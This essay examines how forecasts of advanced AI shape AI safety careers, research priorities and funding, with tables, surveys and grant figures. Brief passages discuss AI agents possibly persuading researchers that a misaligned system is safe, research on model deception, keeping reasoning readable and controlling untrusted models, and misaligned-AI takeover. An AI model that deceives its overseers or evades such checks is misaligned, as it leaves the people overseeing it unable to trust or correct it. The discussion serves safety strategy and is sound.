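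Pay is an obvious explanation. At the 99th percentile, yearly earnings in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while those in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, a 400% increase, compared with 75% among scientists in general. The true gap is probably larger, because the records leave out gains from shares and unexercised stock options.

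Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with researchers who moved between universities. Three years later, those who had joined industry published 64% fewer papers than expected from the comparison, received more than six times as many patents and earned 63% more. The two groups had been on similar paths before they moved, which makes it more likely that the new job caused the difference. But some people may have joined companies because they already wanted to write fewer papers.

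Access to computing power could also explain why researchers moved. The large companies that attracted young researchers after 2017 had the money, data and chips to train much bigger models. Because these companies offered both high pay and better equipment, the study can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that researchers were moving in growing numbers well before forecast timelines for advanced AI shortened sharply after 2020.

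The data end before ChatGPT came out, so shorter timelines could explain more of the recent moves. In 2026, Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* listed the attractions as data, computing power, pay and the chance to work on a problem that people describe as the world's most urgent. The urgency could reflect a short timeline, but the other three would also attract people who expect AGI in 2060. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, also pointed to computing power, data and the prospect of companies going public, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

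Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected most colleagues who had taken leave to join AI companies to stay there. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to poorly equipped students, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese report on professors leaving US universities. Academics who see leave as an easy way to try company work while they wait for better evidence about AGI may therefore no longer want to go back, even though they can.

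Akcigit and colleagues didn't separate safety researchers from other AI scientists, but safety researchers probably care about pay and computing power as well. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind to get the data, computing power and budget for frontier safety research, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on AI and universities. Her reason would apply whether AGI was five or twenty years away.

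Safety researchers might respond more strongly to timelines than other scientists, since many chose their field because they worry about advanced AI. Their publishing might also fall less after they move to a company, because companies have less reason to keep safety methods secret and can improve their reputations by sharing them. But if it fell by anything like 64%, outsiders would learn much less from each researcher who left a university. Giving university safety groups far more computing power would help distinguish the explanations for why researchers leave. If their members still left at the same rate, access to computing couldn't be the main reason.

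### Where safety staff work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimated the workforce at about 1,100, has the most detailed list of employers. Its entries fall roughly into the following groups.

| Employer | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta | 90 | 20 | 110 | 10% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 85 | 136 | 12% |
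| Universities | 131 | 53 | 184 | 17% |
| Nonprofits, smaller companies and others | 332 | 331 | 663 | 61% |
| Total | 604 | 489 | 1,093 | 100% |

The figure for the large companies is probably too low. The analyst counted only teams that worked on safety full time, and a commenter said Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the list. Olson's higher count would raise the large companies' share from 10% to 28%, though a fuller count of academics would lower it.

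The number of safety staff at OpenAI depends heavily on the definition used. Kokotajlo counted about 16 people working on AGI safety there in August 2024, and the 2025 list gives 25 full-time equivalents, including policy staff. Olson puts the number at around 200 in early 2026. OpenAI may have hired many people in between, but Olson probably also included staff who work on the safety of current products. These counts therefore can't show whether safety researchers have moved towards companies as timelines shortened.

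Staff counts can help someone compare particular employers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had only about 10 full-time-equivalent staff in the 2025 list, so one more person would have increased its staff by about 10%, compared with about 0.5% at OpenAI on Olson's figure. 80,000 Hours notes that government bodies struggle to recruit because they can't match company pay.

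## How timelines affect the choice of research

Research reduces risk only if someone finishes it, the people who build or govern AI adopt it, and it still suits the AI systems they have by then. For example, a new way to inspect AI models does no good if it appears a year after companies have handed control to a system they couldn't inspect, or if companies have switched to a design it doesn't work on.

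Quick research projects usually study today's AI systems, so they are likely to finish before advanced AI arrives, but their results may go out of date. Slower projects can produce more lasting results but may not finish in time. The sooner researchers expect advanced AI, the more they should worry about running out of time rather than about their results going out of date.

### Work that AI will soon do faster

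A project can also lose its value because AI makes it easy. Sohl-Dickstein (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, warned scientists at MIT about this in an August 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator*. He thought AI might be able to do their intellectual work in two to five years. Most of all, he wanted them to avoid spending two hard years on something that AI could do in three days by the end of that time. The talk grew out of a conversation with a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years, yet still planned to finish a PhD, do a postdoc and then look for a faculty job.

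He recommended targeted projects in fairly large teams, which can move fast. He thought this would discourage open-ended exploration, and called that "horrifying" but probably unavoidable. He also advised people to avoid problems that bigger models will solve anyway, and to choose methods that improve as computing power grows. Computer scientists once spent whole careers designing ways for programs to recognise images, but larger models trained on more data made that work irrelevant.

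Fast progress in research tools is a reason to pick projects that can use new tools, and a much weaker reason to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would take 24 months with today's tools, and that new tools double the speed of research every six months. Someone who waits nine months and starts with the tools available then would finish about 17 and a half months from now, sooner than someone who starts now and never changes tools. But someone who starts now and adopts each improvement as it comes out would finish in less than 12 months.

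Sohl-Dickstein expected AI to solve open problems in mathematics within about six months. By autumn 2026, AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results, which is a reason for people choosing projects to take his warning seriously.

### Experiments on current models and mathematical foundations

Experiments on current models often take months, and the company that built the model can use the results immediately. The main doubt is whether the results will apply to later systems. Of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024, seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven would have focused on language models regardless of how likely these were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can experiment on a design that doesn't exist yet. *Big Picture AI Safety*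 compares this to watching out for an oncoming truck even though heart disease is more likely to kill you.

One of the experts, Daniel Filan, pointed out that many people once expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, because it was the exciting breakthrough at the time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017. Another change of that size is unlikely to reach every leading company within three years, but it is quite possible within 15.

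Research on mathematical and conceptual foundations could stay useful even if companies changed how they design AI. Agent foundations, for example, studies in general terms how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and pursue goals. A proof about all such reasoners would hold for any design. But these questions have been hard to answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made agent foundations its focus in 2013, and ten years later it thought the whole field had made little progress compared with what safety would require.

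AI might shorten the work considerably, since it may now be able to prove the right theorem in days once a researcher has stated it. But researchers still have to work out which theorem would make a real AI system safe, and they can't use a proof checker to test that choice.

### Policy

Governments usually take years to pass laws, but they can act fast after a shock, so policy work may be worth doing even if advanced AI is three years away. A commenter on a plan for short timelines gave the example of the Patriot Act, which the US passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commenter also thought few people had foreseen how much ChatGPT would increase the US government's interest in AI. Useful policy work may therefore consist of having a proposal ready and knowing which officials to call.

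Policies can go out of date too, particularly if they refer to a specific training method or amount of computing power. But some early decisions last. Sohl-Dickstein's example is email, which has had a common standard since about 1980, so anyone can write to anyone else. Chat programs got a proposed standard about ten years later, and people still can't send messages from one program to another. Rules that governments choose now might similarly shape AI in 2041.

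### Using AI to do alignment research

Researchers can also try to hand the work to AI. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that automated researchers can be scaled up much faster than human ones, because a company only has to buy more chips. But most of the benefit comes once AI does nearly all the tasks. If people still do a tenth of them at their old speed, total output can rise at most tenfold. Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9%, which would allow a hundredfold or thousandfold increase.

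AI that could do safety research could also speed up work on making AI more capable. Leike argued that safety would gain more because fewer people work on it. That is true if both groups get equal numbers of AI workers. If 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 other AI researchers each gained 10,000 AI workers, the safety group would grow elevenfold and the other group would only double. But if AI made everyone ten times as productive, safety research would be just as far behind as before. Whether safety gains more therefore depends largely on how companies divide their chips between the two kinds of research.

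AI agents can already do parts of alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of whether a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more. The agents had more working time, about 45 agent-days against 14 person-days, but the gap in results is large. According to the headline, the gains vanished in production, so the work met the first condition, finishing in time, but failed in real systems.

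In a second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each agent had to fix one known fault, such as deception or flattery, and existing tests measured whether the fix worked. Starting the agents off with ideas written by people didn't improve their results. According to the paper, this suggests that such agents might not need guidance from experienced researchers. If so, a person starting a two-year project to fix a well-understood fault is making the mistake that Sohl-Dickstein described.

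Anthropic considers this kind of task comparatively safe to automate because it has an objective test for success. Other tasks have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could convince researchers that a dangerously misaligned system was safe, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. People also make mistakes in this research, but according to the paper, AI's mistakes are likely to be harder to find, and more alike because the agents share the same training. If ten independent reviewers each had a 30% chance of missing an error, all ten would miss it about six times in a million, but ten copies of one model with the same blind spot could all miss it 30% of the time.

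People who take this approach can therefore contribute most where good tests don't exist. They could build such tests, or find ways to check AI's arguments about questions that people can't easily judge.

### How the ranking changes between 3 and 15 years

The table scores all four kinds of work. Each score is the benefit if the work succeeds, multiplied by the chance that people are using it in time and by the chance that it still applies to the AI that exists then. The numbers are invented but consistent with the reasoning above.

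| Kind of work | Benefit | In use within 3 years, and fits | Score | In use within 15 years, and fits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on current models | 10 | 80% × 90% | 7.2 | 100% × 20% | 2.0 |
| Using AI for alignment research | 20 | 40% × 80% | 6.4 | 90% × 30% | 5.4 |
| Policy | 20 | 25% × 90% | 4.5 | 70% × 50% | 7.0 |
| Mathematical foundations | 30 | 5% × 80% | 1.2 | 60% × 70% | 12.6 |

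Experiments on current models rank first and foundational research last if advanced AI is three years away, and the order reverses if it is 15 years away. For someone unsure which date is right, foundational research is the best choice on these numbers if the chance of the early date is below about 58%, and experiments are best if it is above about 81%. Between those two probabilities, the best choice is using AI for alignment research, even though it doesn't rank first at either date.

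The ranking depends on AI's progress in mathematics. If AI tools raised the chance of finishing and adopting foundational work within three years from 5% to 30%, that work would tie with experiments even on the early date. The ranking also depends on the researcher's own ability, so someone three times as good at policy as at experiments should probably do policy on either timeline.

### What safety leaders wanted in early 2026

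In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and in work on other threats to humanity's survival. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and do them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. The definition included physical jobs, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates if it had not.

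The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range from 2027 to 2045. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%.

Respondents then said whether each problem should get more or fewer of the community's resources, on a scale from −2 to +2. They most wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state (average +0.78, with 43 of the 59 wanting more or much more). Work on making the future better, beyond preventing disaster, averaged +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources.

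That last average combines people who expected AGI by 2032, who leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, with people who expected it later, who leaned substantially towards fewer. This fits the arguments about neglectedness. But people who expected AGI earlier also tended to think the overall risk was higher, so their view of the risk, rather than their timelines, may explain the difference. The link between expected date and perceived risk was weak (a correlation of −0.25, or about 6% of the variation), and the results don't separate the two explanations.

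Respondents could also choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 who answered, 15%, or about nine people, chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14 areas. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations formed the top group. A respondent could consider technical research the most important area and still think additional resources would do more elsewhere.

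One critic argued that the organisers had influenced the answers. The critic said that they had invited people who largely shared one outlook, and that prominent members of the community had argued for more work on human takeovers in memos on the event's reading list. The critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that some memos and talks had promoted this topic, and that some people had seen them before answering. But the organiser thought many had answered before reading the memos, and said that after a short initial period attendees' votes determined how the memos were ranked. Neither had full data on who had read what. Comparing early answers with late ones would help show whether the memos had influenced them.

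The memos explain the high score for human takeovers better than they explain the split over misaligned AI, because people who expected AGI early and people who expected it late had the same reading list. The same critic suspected that the question confused people. Some may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others wanted the whole field to grow. Nobody in the sample put their 50% date for AGI after 2045, so the survey can't show what people who think AGI is far away would choose to work on.

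### MIRI's turn from research to policy

MIRI has changed direction several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a new research programme that relied more on engineering, and in December 2020 it reported that the programme had "largely failed".

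In 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made policy and public communication its main priorities. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. It wanted governments to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project.

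Timelines were part of the reason. MIRI's staff already expected advanced AI soon, and some found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

But nine years is a long time for many kinds of research. MIRI gave up on solving alignment in time because it thought the work would take much longer than that, while Leike aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. Someone choosing research therefore needs to forecast both when AI will arrive and how long the research will take, and the second forecast can matter more. MIRI's choice also depended on a change in politics. A magazine article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium got a better reception than MIRI expected, and senators invited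 MIRI's chief executive to a forum on AI.

MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. One staff member disagreed with the change and argued in the announcement that MIRI was better at research. This person wanted technical work that would support regulation, such as safety standards, and expected more from influencing AI companies than from new laws in the next one to three years. A reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and discourage people from doing technical research.

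By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) was setting up several new teams for the strategy. It had enough money for about two years.

### OpenAI's four-year target

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI believed superintelligence could arrive before 2030. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research at a roughly human level, then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

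Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, told Filan that they had chosen four years as an ambitious but achievable goal that would still leave them with something usable if AI progressed very fast. He worked backwards from mid-2027: by mid-2025 they would need to know which techniques to use, and by mid-2026 they would need to have mostly finished the automated researcher. If AI progressed too slowly to do useful research, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence looked likely to come sooner, they would have to change the plan.

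The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so members to other teams. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% a year or 5% a year for four years. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

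The forecast influenced the team's goal and method, but nothing in Kahn's account suggests that a new forecast ended the team. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and without Sutskever the team had nobody influential enough to argue for its chips. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they would emphasize testing models in development much more than theories about making later models safe.

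A researcher who joins a four-year programme should ask whether the employer will support it for that long. If the employer has a 30% chance of cancelling it each year, the programme has only about a 24% chance of lasting all four years, whatever happens to AI.

### Hobbhahn's call for a short-timeline plan

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, asked what AI companies should do if AI could replace a top researcher at one of them by 2027. This was his median forecast, but he argued that companies needed a plan even if the chance was only 10%. He imagined a company willing to follow his advice as long as it caused no more than three months' delay.

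He assumed that with two or three years left, researchers would have better versions of existing tools but no breakthroughs, governments would change little, and AGI would use much the same design as current models. In his view, companies at a minimum had to prevent anyone from stealing the most capable models and be able to trust the first AI that greatly sped up alignment research.

His highest priorities were understanding when models deceive people, keeping models' written reasoning readable, better tests, strong security, and ways to use models safely without trusting them. His second group was basic research on how models work and on how to supervise AI that is smarter than people. He wanted this research to continue but thought it was too risky to depend on when so little time remained.

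The timeline had a more direct effect here than at MIRI or OpenAI because it determined which projects were on the list. A researcher who accepted his priorities but expected AI in 2040 would have much less reason to put basic research second.

Hobbhahn also wondered whether people should stop doing most experiments themselves and instead write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out later. The 2026 experiment in which human ideas didn't help suggests that such proposals would add little to work on well-understood faults. They might still be useful for problems where nobody has agreed on what counts as success.

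Readers of *What's the short timeline plan?* mostly objected to its assumptions. One thought it left out much of the work that could make the US government act sooner or more wisely, and suggested demonstrations of dangerous abilities, briefings for senior officials, emergency plans, and advice for companies that fall far behind the leader. Another, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy, broadly liked the plan but objected to its "doom mentality", particularly the claim that leaving out any of the top priorities would probably lead to catastrophe.

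### Slowing AI down

Another response to short timelines is to try to lengthen them. One reply to Ord was that the sooner advanced AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment first, so the field should do less alignment research and more work to slow AI development.

Diminishing returns are one reason that delaying advanced AI may be more valuable when timelines are short. Suppose the number of researchers stays constant and the chance of success rises with the logarithm of their total work. A three-year delay doubles the time available for research if AI is three years away, but adds only a fifth if it is 15 years away. The delay then raises the chance of success nearly four times as much in the short timeline.

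But a campaign for a delay also has to succeed in time. If it is only a tenth as likely to succeed within three years as within 15, it is worth more on the longer timeline. Hobbhahn didn't expect companies to accept more than a short delay, and MIRI had little hope of a treaty. One respondent to the 2026 survey agreed that a pause would be hard to achieve, but thought it deserved much more effort because the alternatives were so fragile.

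*Enough about AI timelines* argues that a pause makes sense on almost any timeline, so people who support one don't need to change their strategy whenever a new model comes out. This is an advantage over research that depends on a particular date.

Some forecasters have also begun recommending policy. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as a wish list. The plan sets out the best course of action they can think of and what might happen if people followed it.

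### Which technical areas have the most organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has the most detailed data on what technical researchers work on. It assigns each organisation one category. The table adds up the entries still active in 2025.

| Category | Organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | 15 | 190 | 31% |
| Safety of language models | 14 | 82 | 14% |
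| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations, other theory and provably safe AI | 5 | 13 | 2% |
| Testing models' abilities and behaviour | 3 | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 3 | 29 | 5% |
| Everything else | 11 | 47 | 8% |

The categories with the most organisations are mixed research, language models and interpretability. Testing has only three organisations, but one of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, has 50 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Seven of the ten interpretability organisations and all three testing organisations opened in 2023 or later. MIRI left foundational work, and the analysis counted it as 10 FTEs of agent foundations until 2024 and as 5 FTEs of advocacy after that.

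The categories are crude. All 40 of Anthropic's technical safety staff fall under interpretability, though the company also does other safety research, and all 30 at Google DeepMind fall under mixed. Some people in the mixed category may work on theory. Even so, the field clearly does far more experimental than foundational work, as one would expect if its researchers thought advanced AI would arrive soon.

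The imbalance in this table may have causes other than timelines. Experiments on language models produce results quickly, which helps people publish papers and find jobs, and companies will pay for research that improves their products. Whatever its cause, the imbalance matters to someone choosing a topic, because ten more people would increase the foundational workforce by more than three quarters and the interpretability workforce by about 8%.

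## How timelines affect funding

Many people in AI safety depend on philanthropic funders for their income, so a funder's timeline can affect their careers as much as their own does. A funder with more money than it can spend well this year has to decide how much to give now and how much to invest and give later.

### Spending now or investing

Waiting has two advantages: the money earns a return, and the funder learns which projects work. The main risk is that AI arrives first, when it is too late to pay for preparation. For a grant that the funder could make this year or next:

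Value of waiting a year ÷ value of spending now = (1 + r) × (1 + k) × (1 − h)

Here r is the investment return after inflation, k is how much more good each dollar does because of what the funder has learned, and h is the chance that AI arrives during the year. Waiting is better if the result is above 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 7% and k is 5%. The first two terms multiply to about 1.12, so waiting is better unless h is above 11%. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, h is about 4.5% when the median is 15 years away and about 13% when it is five years away. A $10 million grant made after a five-year delay would then do as much good as $14.2 million today on the longer timeline, but only as much as $9 million on the shorter one. Waiting and giving now are equally good when the median is about six years away.

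The answer also depends heavily on k, which can be negative. A dollar that helps start an organisation today may do more good than one that arrives after others have funded it. If k is −5%, waiting is worse whenever h is above about 1.6%, so even someone with a median forecast of 40 years should spend now. Diminishing returns favour spreading spending over time, because a funder that spent everything this year would soon run out of good projects. In practice, funders have to choose what share to spend each year.

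### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk, and spends it on research and on influence over AI developers. In the model, returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more progress, and doubling spending on influence produces only 15% more. Influence also fades, and half of it is lost in under three years, for example because another company takes the lead.

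The funder tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well:

Chance of success = sum over all years t of p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t)

Here p(t) comes from the funder's timeline, and Q(t) is the chance that AGI arriving in year t goes well, given the research and influence built up by then. The last term is a 2% yearly discount, mostly to account for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Q follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last money spent achieves little, while the money in between achieves a lot.

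The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Where the paper gives different figures in different places, the table shows the range.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median AGI arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending at most 3% a year. They tentatively concluded that it should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%.

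Timelines matter most if the problem is hard. A funder that expects AGI soon has no time to build up more money, so it spends fast, while one that expects AGI much later can save until it can afford enough work to reach the steep part of the curve. But a funder that expects AGI by 2030 should sometimes save, if success by then is almost hopeless and a few decades of preparation would help a lot. A funder that expects it in 2050 should sometimes spend fast, if influence will soon become much more expensive.

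The choice of spending schedule also matters more when AGI is close. At medium difficulty with a median AGI forecast of 2030, the best schedule does 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year. With a hard problem and a median of 2050, it does less than 2% better.

The model's roughly 40 inputs are weak. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, but sometimes no more. The model also leaves out safety research that the funder doesn't pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines.

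The model starts with Cook's estimate that the community had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. That estimate became wrong the month after the paper came out, when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Halving the starting money lowers the modeled chance of success by about 31%. Slower growth in the money also lowers the best spending rate, but that rate is still higher than what the community was spending at the time.

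Such models might favour spending because money has no other use in them. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used an earlier, simpler model that gives some value to money left over after AGI, and found that shorter timelines still favoured faster spending.

### How Coefficient Giving's spending grew

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began funding AI safety in 2015, and a year later estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. So it entered the field because the stakes seemed high, even though it thought transformative AI was unlikely to arrive that soon.

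Open Philanthropy had given more than $450 million in over 310 grants by early 2025, according to its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy) *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The organization committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Some of these grants cover two or three years, so yearly spending will rise more slowly than commitments.

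In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), wrote that the organisation had spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024. It had struggled to hire senior staff, had been disappointed by the results of earlier grants, and had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive. Timelines seemed to have shortened, but he left open whether Good Ventures should therefore spend significantly faster. That depended largely on whether enough good projects could use the money quickly.

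Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much more accurately than he had. But he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might put long-term growth first. By late summer, AI giving was on course to nearly triple.

Emily Oehlsen, who leads the AI grantmaking, listed shorter timelines as the first reason for this urgency. Her own timelines had shortened because of AI agents that write code, the companies' revenue and her daily use of AI. Her second reason was that many new donors might be coming, and organisations that grew now would be able to use their money well. She also thought most of the work was worth doing even if timelines were long.

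This is better evidence than most of what we have on individual careers, because the decision-makers publicly cited timelines as a reason at the time. But it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to timelines. When technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving said the main reason was that better models had made experiments more useful. Good Ventures was also eager to give faster, and its founders already planned to spend their fortune within their lifetimes.

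Using their model, Cook and Corlouer recommend that a funder with a median forecast of 2030 for advanced AI spend 25–35% of its money each year. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion a year would match that rate if Good Ventures has set aside about $2.9–4 billion for AI. If the fund is much larger, Coefficient Giving is spending more slowly than Cook and Corlouer recommend for that timeline.

Open Philanthropy's strategy still covers several timelines. In 2025 Claire Zabel launched a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different dates. Open Philanthropy's large call for proposals that year, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, had a similar mix. It offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. One aim was to make AI agents safe in case they could do most knowledge work within a few years. Another, which might take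 years of basic research, was to find methods that would still work on superintelligence. But the call set a high bar for purely conceptual research and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, so applicants with the slowest projects faced the hardest competition.

### Smaller and faster funders

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new research organisation called Resolution. A small grant can let someone test whether they are good at research without joining an organisation. But the Fund is in transition and may pay late, which matters more to a person living on a six-month grant than to an institute with a year's money in reserve.

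The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) hires people who know the field to review applications for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. This lets SFF operate with few permanent staff, but the reviewers have less time to learn about each project than permanent staff would.

### How grants affect careers

A grant's length determines how far ahead its recipient can plan. The 2025 call funded single projects, typically lasting six months to two years, and aimed to decide on applications within about two months. To avoid a gap in pay, a researcher on a six-month grant would have to reapply after about four months, while one on a two-year grant could wait about 22. The call also offered new professors money to set up labs, which suits longer timelines better because a lab can train PhD students for decades.

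A funder with short timelines has a reason to prefer fellowships to PhDs. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe support for both fellowships and graduate study, and write that society has to build the field "on a deadline".

If Coefficient Giving's two sets of figures count grants in the same way, technical research grew from about 27% of its wider AI safety total in 2024 to 45% in 2025. Funding for the rest, which includes training and recruitment, still rose from about $122 million to $194 million. Shorter timelines would be expected to shift funding from preparation towards direct work, but better experiments would have had the same effect. The totals also don't separate fellowships from PhDs.

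The public grants database may not show that split reliably. Berger warned in 2025 that the database was becoming a less accurate picture of the organisation's work because it generally leaves out money from other donors.

Short timelines haven't made all grants shorter. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Epoch had received less than half that amount over the previous four years, so its yearly funding will be more than two and a half times as high. We can't infer a general trend from two well-established groups, but their grants make sense even if advanced AI arrives soon, because experienced researchers are more likely to leave a secure job for a nonprofit that can promise to pay them for several years.

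The clearest change is in who gets money to start new projects. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers used to rely more on applications. Now they often decide what is missing, look for a founder and help that person set up an organisation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, says they made this change as their timelines shortened, because many important projects had attracted no good applications. They also closed an open call for proposals to free up staff time.

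Experienced people gain most from this. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got initial approval from Coefficient Giving for $10 million towards an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after they first spoke. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, is another example. In 2026 Coefficient Giving also launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders. Oehlsen thinks many staff at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. A student with an unusual idea and no track record has lost one place to apply, but may benefit later if the new organisations hire junior staff.

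### Whether money or people are scarcer

According to the recruitment post, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but too few people are available to decide where the money should go. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year, according to the post. Coefficient Giving extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

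One commenter, who has sometimes reviewed applications for SFF, didn't see how this could be true and named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. The commenter argued that if SFF's temporary reviewers could find good grants in a month or two, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and that if they couldn't, SFF was doing harm.

The post's author replied that an organisation could be doing well and still have a funding gap. It might want money from other donors, or its next project might be good but not good enough. Coefficient Giving might also have funded it recently or not had time to review it again. Most of the new staff time would go to strategy and finding founders, which take much longer per dollar than answering applications.

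Both can be right. The field as a whole can have plenty of money while a particular nonprofit runs short, because one large funder's staff can review only so many grants. Even so, the reply partly supports the commenter. If established groups could use more money well, giving it to them quickly might be better than holding it while staff look for the perfect founder. Berger acknowledged this tension in his letter. New organisations take far more work per dollar at first, but they can later grow to use much more money. That growth takes several years, so shorter timelines strengthen the case for funding existing groups.

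Short timelines have worsened a shortage of founders that began before the 2026 boom. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team wrote that funders got no promising applications for most of the work they wanted, including ways to verify international AI treaties and better systems for reporting incidents. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer wrote that funders had too few people to vet projects and too few projects that could grow.

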